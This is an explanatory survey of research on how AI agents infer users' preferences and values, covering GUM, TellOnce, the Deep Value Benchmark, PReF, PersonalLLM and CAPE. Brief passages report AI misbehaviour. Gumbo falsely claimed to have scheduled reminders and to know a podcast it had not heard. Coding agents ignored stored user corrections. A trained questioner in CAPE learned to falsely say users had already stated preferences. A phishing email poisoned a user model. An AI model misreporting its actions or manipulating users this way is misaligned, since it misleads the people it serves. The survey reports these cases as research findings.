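The study was small, so it is better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it does. Participants labelled 20.69% of suggestions as on the right track but badly carried out. Gumbo told one person that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, though it had no way to do so. It told another how a podcast related to their work, though it hadn't listened to the podcast. It also suggested things people were already doing or had finished.

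Some propositions were accurate but unwelcome. GUM inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix bugs in a research project, and both marked these as correct. Reactions ranged from amusement to feeling judged, though a participant whose GUM inferred their stress over unread messages felt validated. Another participant wanted to hide all propositions about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. Gumbo could still use hidden propositions, and may need them to identify where someone could use help.

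In the email study, one participant's GUM made a more dangerous error by treating a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests, with fairly high confidence. An attacker could cause this error on purpose, and every application that relied on the GUM would then act on the false proposition. Shaikh and colleagues suggest filtering such messages, as email programs filter spam, or asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

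### Testing a guess by writing with it

Writing samples are a narrower record than a screen, but they allow a direct test. If an agent has inferred someone's preferences correctly, following them should produce something close to what the person wrote. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, built a method on this idea. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, refined the method and called it PROSE.

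The agent first writes a draft for the task using the preferences it has inferred so far. A language model compares the draft with the user's own version and edits the list of preferences to explain the differences. The agent then writes a new draft and compares again, for up to three rounds in PREDICT and five in PROSE.

Next, PREDICT splits the inferred preference into components and checks each one against the user's earlier samples, so that it can remove a wrong component without losing a correct one. Suppose the agent has inferred "write with emojis and alliteration" from one email. A language model scores how well each of three samples supports each component, from −2 for a strong contradiction to 2 for strong support. PREDICT removes components that average below 0.25. If emojis score 2, 2 and 1 (an average of 1.67) and alliteration scores 2, −1 and −1 (an average of 0), it keeps the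 emojis and drops the alliteration.

The researchers scored their results on a scale where 0 is writing with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is writing with the true list of preferences. PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER, an earlier method that infers preferences in a single step. In a simple game of collecting coloured shapes, PREDICT scored 66 points higher than an agent trained to copy the user's moves. PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points on average across four language models, but about 21 of those points came from better-worded prompts. Repeated drafting accounted for most of the remaining gain. The check against earlier samples added less than 2 points, because the preferences it removed, such as "be concise and direct", were mostly harmless.

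Putting the user's samples in the prompt scored about 84 points on average, compared with 73 for PROSE. Using both scored 88, and 16 human judges preferred the combination to samples alone in 69.4% of comparisons. A written list still has advantages, since the user can read and edit it and it takes up about a tenth of the space. Samples conveyed format better. When the true preference was to write in the style of a tweet, PROSE tended to infer partial substitutes, such as emojis and hashtags.

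GPT-4o played the users in these experiments and followed a fixed list of preferences in every sample. Real people also write emails when they are tired or in a hurry, so a terse message to a colleague may reflect those conditions more than the writer's taste.

### Letting the user correct the model

Users can also check an agent's guesses. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on GUM with Tempo, which groups screenshots into actions, activities and long-term goals that the user can edit. Tempo then prevents later inferences from overwriting the edits. In one case, it had interpreted the first author's messages about ethics paperwork as an attempt to become better known among colleagues. The author deleted that activity, and Tempo moved the evidence to a research activity and merged two of the goals.

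Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of its inferred goals positively for accuracy. A simpler version, without the hierarchy or a background questionnaire, scored 79%, so accuracy again did little to distinguish good user models from ordinary ones. The questionnaire made more difference to whether the goals reflected people's priorities. Participants rated 87% of goals positively on this measure with the questionnaire and 73% without it. But the questionnaire also led Tempo to infer wrongly that one participant was changing career to software engineering. Some participants could see that a goal was wrong but could not say what it should be, and one asked for a few alternatives to choose from.

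*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from the user's reactions to its suggestions instead of from edits. Coco builds its long-term memory with GUM, and the part that watches the screen runs on the user's own computer. Coco treats an accepted suggestion as approval and a dismissed one as a mistake. If it learned only from these reactions, it could avoid mistakes by never making suggestions, so it also searches its records for times when it made no suggestion and the user then got stuck, repeated a task or asked an AI for help.

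Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues measured its timing with an F1 score, which combines the share of suggestions that people welcomed with the share of their needs that Coco detected. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six people received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received some by the end. The score counts a missed need only when the user asked Coco for help, so it probably overstates the share of needs that Coco detected. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting better at using Coco.

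In tests on simulated users, the benefit of this learning depended on the user. With the same underlying model, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a user who liked trying AI help, but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. The rate of false alarms rose from 5% to 25%. The model had rarely offered help at the start, so most of what it learned was to offer help more often.

A spoken correction gives an agent more information than a dismissal because the user says what the agent should have done. But an agent can easily store the correction and then ignore it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 cases in which coding agents had gone against one person's corrections. It used some of these cases to test six models on new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed a preference the person had already expressed.

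| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents with Mem0 therefore still broke 57.5% of the preferences. Some agents retrieved the correction, or even repeated it in their plan, and then did the task the old way. Checking the agent's work helped, but choosing the relevant rules for it did not.

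TellOnce automates those checks. When a user corrects the agent, a language model works out what should change and where the change applies. A traveller who says "no flights before seven" may mean every trip or only the one with the children. If the scope is unclear, TellOnce does not activate the rule. For a clear rule, it writes a check and some test cases, and a separate call to a language model labels the cases without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every case. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or make the agent revise its answer.

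TellOnce had the lowest rate of broken preferences in all six comparisons, which used three invented users and three models. In travel planning, agents using TellOnce broke a preference in 13% to 15% of answers, compared with 38% to 57% for agents with no memory of earlier tasks. On a harder set of tasks, the rate was 35% to 69% with TellOnce and nearly 100% without memory. The agents completed the tasks about as well as before. Most of the improvement in travel planning came from giving agents the rules, while the checks mattered more on the harder tasks. On those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke preferences in 55.5% of rounds when it had the relevant rules as text and in 39.2% with the full system.

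### What records leave out

A screen recorder only records activity on one device. A Gumbo participant noticed that their GUM was missing what they did on their phone. Tempo's users said their relationships and health were missing too, so Tempo's goals leaned towards work. Missing evidence can mislead an agent as much as the evidence it has. For example, someone who arranges their social life by phone may seem to do nothing but work if the agent only has data from their laptop.

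Sapkota and colleagues warn that on a shared device, another person's activity could change the goals the agent infers for the user. For example, if a couple share a travel account and one of them pays extra for direct flights because they hate changing planes, the agent may apply that preference when the other books a trip alone. The phishing email caused the same kind of error.

The gap between what people do and what they value is hardest to detect when it comes from constraints on their choices. When Shaikh fed exercise logs into his own GUM, it inferred that he was "prioritizing their paper deadline over routine physical exercise". He may have had little choice that week, in which case the missed exercise is no evidence of how much he values it. Records usually show what a person chose but not what else they could have done, and even when a person had other options, a habit may not reflect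 a value.

People may also change their behaviour because they know the program is recording them. During Tempo's week-long trial, one participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp completely. Others forgot about the recording, so they behaved more naturally but also stopped using the controls to pause it.

The user could often fill these gaps, most of which would remain even with more screenshots. One Gumbo participant suggested that the assistant ask about propositions it was unsure of before acting on them. The wedding guest could say in a few words whether they already own a suit.

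## Values or surface habits: the Deep Value Benchmark

Even a complete record of someone's choices can fit several accounts of what they care about. Suppose a patient keeps accepting longer waits to see doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns that the patient wants a say in their treatment will recommend doctors in any specialty who explain things well, but one that learns "prefers family medicine" may steer the patient away from a specialist who would suit them better. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which kind of pattern language models learn.

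### Splitting up features that always went together

In each trial, the model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one invented user made between two AI agents. The preferred value always comes with the same surface feature, so either the value or the feature could explain every choice. The test question swaps the pairing.

| | One agent | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, formal language | Acts justly, informal language |
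| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Acts justly, formal language |

The model has generalised from the value if it predicts that the user will pick the informal agent that avoids harm, and from the wording if it predicts the formal agent that acts justly. The score is the share of test questions on which the prediction follows the value, and random guessing would give 0.5.

The benchmark covers 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and correcting past errors, and five come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as security and tradition. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 that human raters considered shallow, roughly neutral and widely applicable. The choices are set in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one legal example, the user prefers agents that prevent harm and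 send regular updates over agents that correct past errors and report only when necessary.

The researchers also checked that people could recognise the values in the descriptions. When participants knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. When they knew the two combinations of value and surface feature, they matched each combination to the right description in 98% of 210 trials.

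### Nine models, all below chance

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave 12,000 test questions to each of nine models. They then tried two other prompts on a smaller set of questions. One asked for a short step-by-step rationale, and the other told the model to follow the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values | Step-by-step rationale |
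|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, though the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five comparisons within a family. Scores also varied by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time. Step-by-step rationales may have lowered the scores because they often mentioned the surface features.

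The users are invented and the examples fit both explanations equally well, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.3 that the user cares about avoiding harm and 0.7 that they care about formal language, and that users follow what they care about nine times in ten. After forty examples that fit both explanations equally well, those probabilities are unchanged. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the models' priors, which would explain why the number of examples made almost no difference to the scores. A single choice that separates the two features would be far more informative. If the user picked an informal agent that avoids harm over a formal one that acts justly, the probability that they care about avoiding harm would rise from 0.3 to 0.79.

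Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't give people the main task, so there is no human score for comparison. Someone who has seen a user choose regular updates 40 times could reasonably expect that user to want them again. The researchers accept that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

Even when explicitly instructed to follow the user's values, models did worse than guessing. When the researchers told models which value the user preferred, as they had told the human participants, the models predicted the matching choice 95% of the time. The models could apply a stated value but struggled to infer one from the user's choices.

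All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones. Current models may well do better, but neither greater size nor written reasoning helped in these tests.

### Goals and mistakes that produce the same behaviour

In the benchmark, one well-chosen observation could separate the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder problem that remains even if an agent knows what a person would do in every possible situation. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it.

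The paper represents what a person wants as a reward function, *R*, and the way they turn wants into actions, including all their biases, as a planner, *p*. Together these produce the person's policy, π, which is what they do in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The agent can observe π but has to infer both *p* and *R*. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

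| What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | What she expects | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | By the odds | She will win | Calls |
| To flatter Bob by letting him win | By his confidence | Bob will win | Calls |

If Bob's hand is in fact weak, the second Alice has the opposite goal to the first, and a mistaken belief hides the difference. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would reveal her goal only if the observer already assumes that she would then act sensibly. Without that assumption, the observer can always reverse both the goal and the planner and get the same behaviour. For example, a traveller who wants cheap flights and is good at finding them makes the same bookings as one who wants expensive flights and gets every decision backwards.

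Armstrong and Mindermann show that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An agent with no assumptions about human error therefore cannot rule out goals under which its actions would be very bad. Its worst-case regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

When several theories fit the data, people usually choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The reversed traveller needs only two extra minus signs, so that explanation is barely less simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. GUM came close to that explanation when it treated missed workouts as a sign of priorities.

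Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of each such bias. Their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

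### Assumptions and questions that narrow the field

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a person's behaviour given a goal is an average over the possible planners:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

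The likelihood can't be computed without some prior over planners, P(*p*). The flight example at the start made this kind of assumption by giving a traveller who wants the cheapest fare a 0.2 probability of paying extra for a direct flight. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient.

When people make systematic errors, an agent can misread what they want if it relies on the common assumption that people usually choose what is best for them, with some random errors. Suppose a traveller always reaches the airport an hour before an international flight. They may be comfortable with the risk of missing it, or they may hate that risk and always underestimate the queues. An agent that treats errors as random will become more confident with each trip that the traveller is comfortable with the risk.

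The agent could instead ask, "How likely do you think you are to miss this flight?" Someone who answers "almost no chance" has probably misjudged the queues. An answer is also behaviour, so in theory it has the same problem as any other action. But the agent only has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is a much weaker assumption than that they usually do what is best for them.

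In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a way to collect such answers in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Their system used a language model to find ten features that might drive people's choices in each domain, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, it showed participants what it would infer about their preferences and let them correct it. The system predicted later choices better when limited to these features than when it used random combinations of features. Participants' corrections could improve the predictions further, and consistently made people more likely to endorse the results.

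An explanation can also determine which value a model learns from the same choices. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic gave two models documents that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. It then trained both models on those preferences, and each generalised to the value in its own documents. The experiment concerned the models' own values, not their beliefs about a user, but an agent that knows a user's reasons could likewise tell which value explains the user's choices.

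### Hypothetical choices, self-reports and real behaviour

Attitudes to risk are a practical case of this problem. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two diners who make the same booking for different reasons. Kate much prefers a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does. She has a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one, but books the mediocre one to be safe. Tate doesn't mind risk, but he books the mediocre restaurant because he dislikes the fashionable one's food. If the fashionable restaurant started taking reservations, Kate would want to switch and Tate would not. An agent that knows only about their bookings can't predict this.

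Economists often measure attitudes to risk with hypothetical choices. A travel agent of this kind might offer the user two routes:

| Route | 40% chance | 60% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long layover | 14 hours | 16 hours | 15.2 hours |
| Short layover | 8 hours | 20 hours | 15.2 hours |

The averages are equal, so someone who cares only about average travel time would have no preference, while someone who picks the long layover is avoiding risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on this method, although it looks precise. In experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, people avoided risk more when the money was real than when it was hypothetical, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when it was real. Even which people appear most cautious depends on the method used. An agent that fits a detailed model to such answers may mostly learn the quirks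 of the questions.

General self-reports did better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude to risk. Self-reports, including answers about smoking and traffic offences, also predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Reports about particular occasions are weaker evidence, because people forget details, remember unusual events better and may want to look good. Few travellers, for example, could say accurately how early they arrived for each of their last ten flights.

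Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, because it is what the agent has to match. A trading app, for example, can record what a person bought and the prices of the alternatives that day. But the person may never have looked at those alternatives, so the purchase does not show that they rejected them. The researchers suggest asking follow-up questions, such as how satisfied the person was with the trade.

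Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that the agent first ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then use the answer to place them in one of five broad categories. For international flights, the agent might plan for someone who answers 0 or 1 to arrive six hours early, someone in the middle three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour and feedback, but only within the same area of life, because someone who is relaxed about airports may be very cautious with their pension. In the German survey, a single trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes across areas, so the question is a reasonable starting point, but the agent still has a good deal to learn. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this approach to work better than learning alone, but they have not tested it.

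People's general statements about what they value predict some of their preferences better than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated responses from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but their priorities did not predict how they responded to measurable features of the text, such as length. Requests for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, did predict that a person would give length less credit. An agent deciding how long its answers should be will therefore learn more by asking about length than by asking whether the user values helpfulness.

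For broad values, people tend to trust their own reports over a model's inferences. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their answers to an established questionnaire and the other produced by a language model that had read their casual chats. Without knowing which was which, 75% judged the questionnaire's chart more accurate and 25% the model's. The model was at a disadvantage with values that had never come up in the chats.

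A few real choices also reveal little about an individual. Participants in the study of AI responses differed consistently in how they weighed features such as length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate those differences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved predictions by 1.11 points.

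## Filling gaps from people with similar preferences: PersonalLLM and cold-start questioning

Collaborative filtering uses other people's choices to fill gaps in an agent's information about a user. It comes from the recommender systems of the 1990s. Researchers at Xerox coined the term in 1992 for Tapestry, a program that let colleagues filter email and news by one another's reactions. Two years later, GroupLens used the ratings of people who had agreed with a reader before to predict how much that reader would like an online news article.

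The basic method gives each earlier user a weight for how closely their past ratings match the new user's, then takes a weighted average:

forecast = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight

Suppose the Lisbon traveller needs a hotel. Two earlier guests resemble the traveller with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and they rated a certain hotel 5 and 2 out of 5. The forecast is

(0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 5.1 / 1.2 = 4.25

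An unweighted average would give 3.5. The calculation uses no information about the hotel itself, so it works equally well for films or restaurants, but it needs ratings that overlap. A traveller who has rated nothing can't be matched to similar travellers, so their forecast is just the average. A hotel that nobody has rated gets no forecast. The lack of ratings for new items is a serious problem for an assistant that writes a new answer to every question, because nobody has rated that answer yet.

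### A few dimensions that people share

Another form of collaborative filtering can score new answers. It assumes that people judge answers by the same few qualities, such as detail and warmth, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to each. A user's reward for an answer is then a weighted sum:

r(*x*, *y*) = w₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + w₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + w_Kφ_K(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the question and *y* the answer. Each φ scores the answer on one quality, in the same way for everyone, and each w measures how much this user cares about that quality. The agent can learn the φs from thousands of earlier users, so for a new user it only has to find the K weights.

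Suppose a user's rating is a weighted sum of an answer's scores for detail and warmth, with weights w₁ and w₂. The user gives 5 out of 10 both to an answer that scores 3 on detail and 1 on warmth and to one that scores 1 on detail and 2 on warmth. So 3w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The agent can now predict that the user would give an 8 to any answer that scores 2 on detail and 3 on warmth, even a newly written one.

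Two ratings are enough here because there are only two unknown weights, the ratings are exact and the answers differ in the right way. If the second answer had scored 6 and 2, it would have had twice as much of the same mixture and revealed nothing new. Real ratings are less exact. Chat models also usually learn from comparisons between two answers, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference in reward into a probability:

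P(user prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*y*₁) − r(*y*₂)))

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A single comparison therefore provides less information than an exact rating, so the agent needs more comparisons than it would need ratings.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report that 10 to 20 comparisons from a new user are enough for their method, PReF, whereas a separate reward model for each person would typically need thousands. PReF learns a set of shared qualities from data in which many people judged the same pairs of answers, then estimates how much weight the new user gives each quality. To choose each comparison, it finds the combination of qualities that the user's earlier choices have left most uncertain and generates two answers that differ along it. It then uses the weights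 to steer the language model's answers without retraining the model. With simulated users, five comparisons were enough to beat a reward model trained on everyone's preferences together. With real users, GPT-4o's tailored answers won 67% of comparisons against its default ones.

The qualities PReF finds have no names. Mixing them in new proportions and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves the predictions unchanged, so a high weight on one quality may not correspond to anything the user would recognise, such as a liking for detail.

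Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, dropped the weighted sum. They wanted to fix a fault in ordinary reward models, which average over people who disagree. If half of users want detailed answers and half want short ones, such a model rates the two as equally good and predicts nobody's preference correctly. In their method, one network reads a few of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution, q, over a hidden variable *z*, which stands for whatever makes this person's preferences different. The reward model then takes *z* as an extra input. Training maximises

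average of log P(*choices* | *z*) − D(q(*z*) ‖ p(*z*))

The first term is higher when *z* helps to predict the user's choices. The second penalizes moving q away from p, a prior shared by all users. On language data, the method predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than earlier ones. Because the method produces a distribution rather than a single guess, the agent can measure its uncertainty about a user and choose its questions accordingly.

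*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in weighted-sum methods like PReF. These methods estimate each new user's weights without using patterns in how other people's weights go together, and they produce a point estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

The gains can also be much smaller on messier data. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, trained a model on 1.3 million examples, mostly from the forum site Reddit, that described preferences on 90 dimensions. Given two past interactions per user, it predicted which of two answers the user preferred with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier methods reached 51% with 16 interactions per user.

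### Users built from ten reward models

An agent can look up similar people and copy what they liked instead of estimating weights. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this on 10,402 open-ended prompts. Each prompt came with eight answers from strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All eight were meant to be good, so that choosing between them would be a matter of taste.

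PersonalLLM simulates thousands of users with different tastes by combining ten reward models that other teams had already trained. Each user gives the models different weights. For example, if a user gives a weight of 0.7 to one reward model and 0.3 to another, and these score an answer 4 and 9, the user's score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. Most users put most of their weight on one or two models. Users disagree enough that on about half of the prompts, no answer is the favourite of a majority.

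In the cold-start test, each of 1,000 new users had given feedback on five random prompts. The system had a database of 10,000 earlier users with 50 prompts each. For every prompt, it converted the user's best-liked and least-liked answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. It averaged these differences to get a direction for each user's taste. The system then found the 20 earlier users whose directions were closest to the new user's and pooled their 1,000 records. It picked the three records whose prompts most resembled the new question and put the liked answers into the prompt of a small model, Llama 3 8B, as examples.

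With the best of three ways of representing users, borrowing examples from similar users worked better than giving the model the new user's own five examples. Zollo and colleagues describe the gain as small, and part of it may not have come from shared taste. The borrowed examples concerned prompts like the new one, whereas the user's own were on random subjects. The researchers did not test borrowing from randomly chosen users.

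The benchmark also favours methods that use weighted sums, because it defines each user's preferences as a weighted sum. It can show which method recovers such preferences best, but not whether real people's preferences fit the formula. The researchers don't claim that its users closely resemble real people. Copying from similar users also creates a privacy problem, because it puts other people's questions into the model's prompt. Zollo and colleagues note that this may be impossible in fields such as medicine, and an unusual combination of tastes can reveal who someone is.

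### Eight methods on the same data

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on different data, which made the results hard to compare. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran eight of these methods on the same three datasets. One had simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, and another had eight users taken from PersonalLLM's reward models. The third had five real people, who had each judged thousands of pairs of Reddit post summaries.

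Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36%. On the judgments of the five real people, nearly all the methods did about equally well. These people agreed so often that a majority vote matched each person's choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for personalization to add.

The best method overall was a single reward model that learned from everyone while keeping a representation of each user. It was up to 6% more accurate than the second-best method, which trained a separate reward model for each person. Other people's data therefore improved accuracy only a little when each user had supplied thousands of comparisons.

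New users, with 30 to 300 comparisons each, were a harder test. Applying the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than no personalization, though there were at most eight users to choose from, so the best match may not have been very similar. Group preference optimization did much better, coming near the accuracy of reward models trained on a user's full data. It trains a small network on data from many people so that it learns to predict preferences from a handful of examples.

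Personalization also damaged other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one user's preferences. They then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Training on the two datasets with strong disagreement lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, while training on the Reddit summaries barely changed them. The researchers call this loss a personalization tax. They measured it in reward models, not in finished assistants, but training an assistant with such a reward model could give the assistant the same weakness. This risk is also a reason to keep safety rules out of the part of the system that adapts to each user.

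### Learning from complete profiles, then asking five questions

A physical therapist and a patient both ask an assistant how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, the patient wants plain advice, and neither is likely to say so. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* to introduce CAPE, a method that first learns from other people which preferences tend to go together, then asks the new user a few questions.

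The data covered 400 problems in medicine, mathematics, social situations and everyday reasoning, with 50 simulated users for each. A user's profile records, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they want things like humour, formal definitions or real-world examples in the answer. CAPE uses 15 such preferences per problem, but the average user cares about only two to four of them, so a question about a randomly chosen preference will usually get the reply that the user has no strong preference.

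CAPE uses each reply to predict preferences it hasn't asked about. One version sorts people into types. Suppose 70% of earlier users were casual and 30% formal, and the new user says they don't want a conversational tone.

| Type | Prior | Likelihood of that reply | Posterior | Chance of wanting formal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Formal | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77 | 0.9 |

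Before the reply, the chance that this user wanted formal definitions was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The reply raised it to 0.23 × 0.1 + 0.77 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72, although the agent never asked about definitions.

The version that worked best uses linear regression instead of types to predict each preference from the replies about the other 14. The system has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

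CAPE picks the next question either by expected information gain over the rest of the profile or by a simpler rule, which selects the preference with the most uncertain prediction. For each subject, the researchers used whichever rule did better in preliminary tests. After five questions, CAPE predicts the complete profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after reinforcement learning, and a program that asks no questions and assumes every user has average preferences. On their scale, 0 is the score for an answer written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100 is the score for one written from the user's true profile.

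| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8, against 68.5 for reinforcement learning and about 25 for prompting. But assuming the user has average preferences already scores 75.5 without asking any questions, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the prompted model had no data about other people and was told to report only preferences supported by evidence in the conversation.

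A model trained with reinforcement learning used the same profiles but did worse than the average in three of the four subjects. There are more than 360,000 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, and in training the model gets only one score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which question helped. The model settled on a fixed routine. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same three opening questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. When two users gave different replies to the same question, the model changed its next question in 0% to 28% of cases, depending on the subject, while CAPE did so in 39% to 62%.

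Adapting the questions mattered much less than interpreting the replies. Asking questions at random lowered CAPE's score by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale, and choosing them carefully saved roughly one question per user. But when the researchers removed what CAPE had learned about which preferences go together, extra questions barely improved on the average.

The simulated users gave short, consistent replies and always knew what they wanted. They could also be too agreeable. When the researchers trained a model with users who elaborated on their replies, it learned to begin its questions by claiming the user had already mentioned a preference. The simulated users went along with this, though a real user would probably object.

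### When the user is unlike everyone else

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the ratings that go into it. If the two guests rated the hotel 5 and 2, the forecast can't be below 2 whatever the weights, so the agent can't predict that this traveller would give it a 1.

Bayesian methods can reach unusual conclusions, but slowly. Suppose that 95% of users want detailed answers and 5% want short ones. A user who wants short answers gives replies that suggest this with probability 0.8, and other users give such replies with probability 0.2. If the replies are independent, the agent's estimate for someone who really does want short answers rises like this:

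| Replies that suggest short answers | Probability that the user wants them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.77 |

The agent's inference is sound, since most people who give one such reply do want detailed answers. But people with unusual preferences always have to answer three questions before the agent adapts to them, while typical users get the right treatment without answering any. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, because an agent that gave everyone detailed answers would be right for 95% of users.

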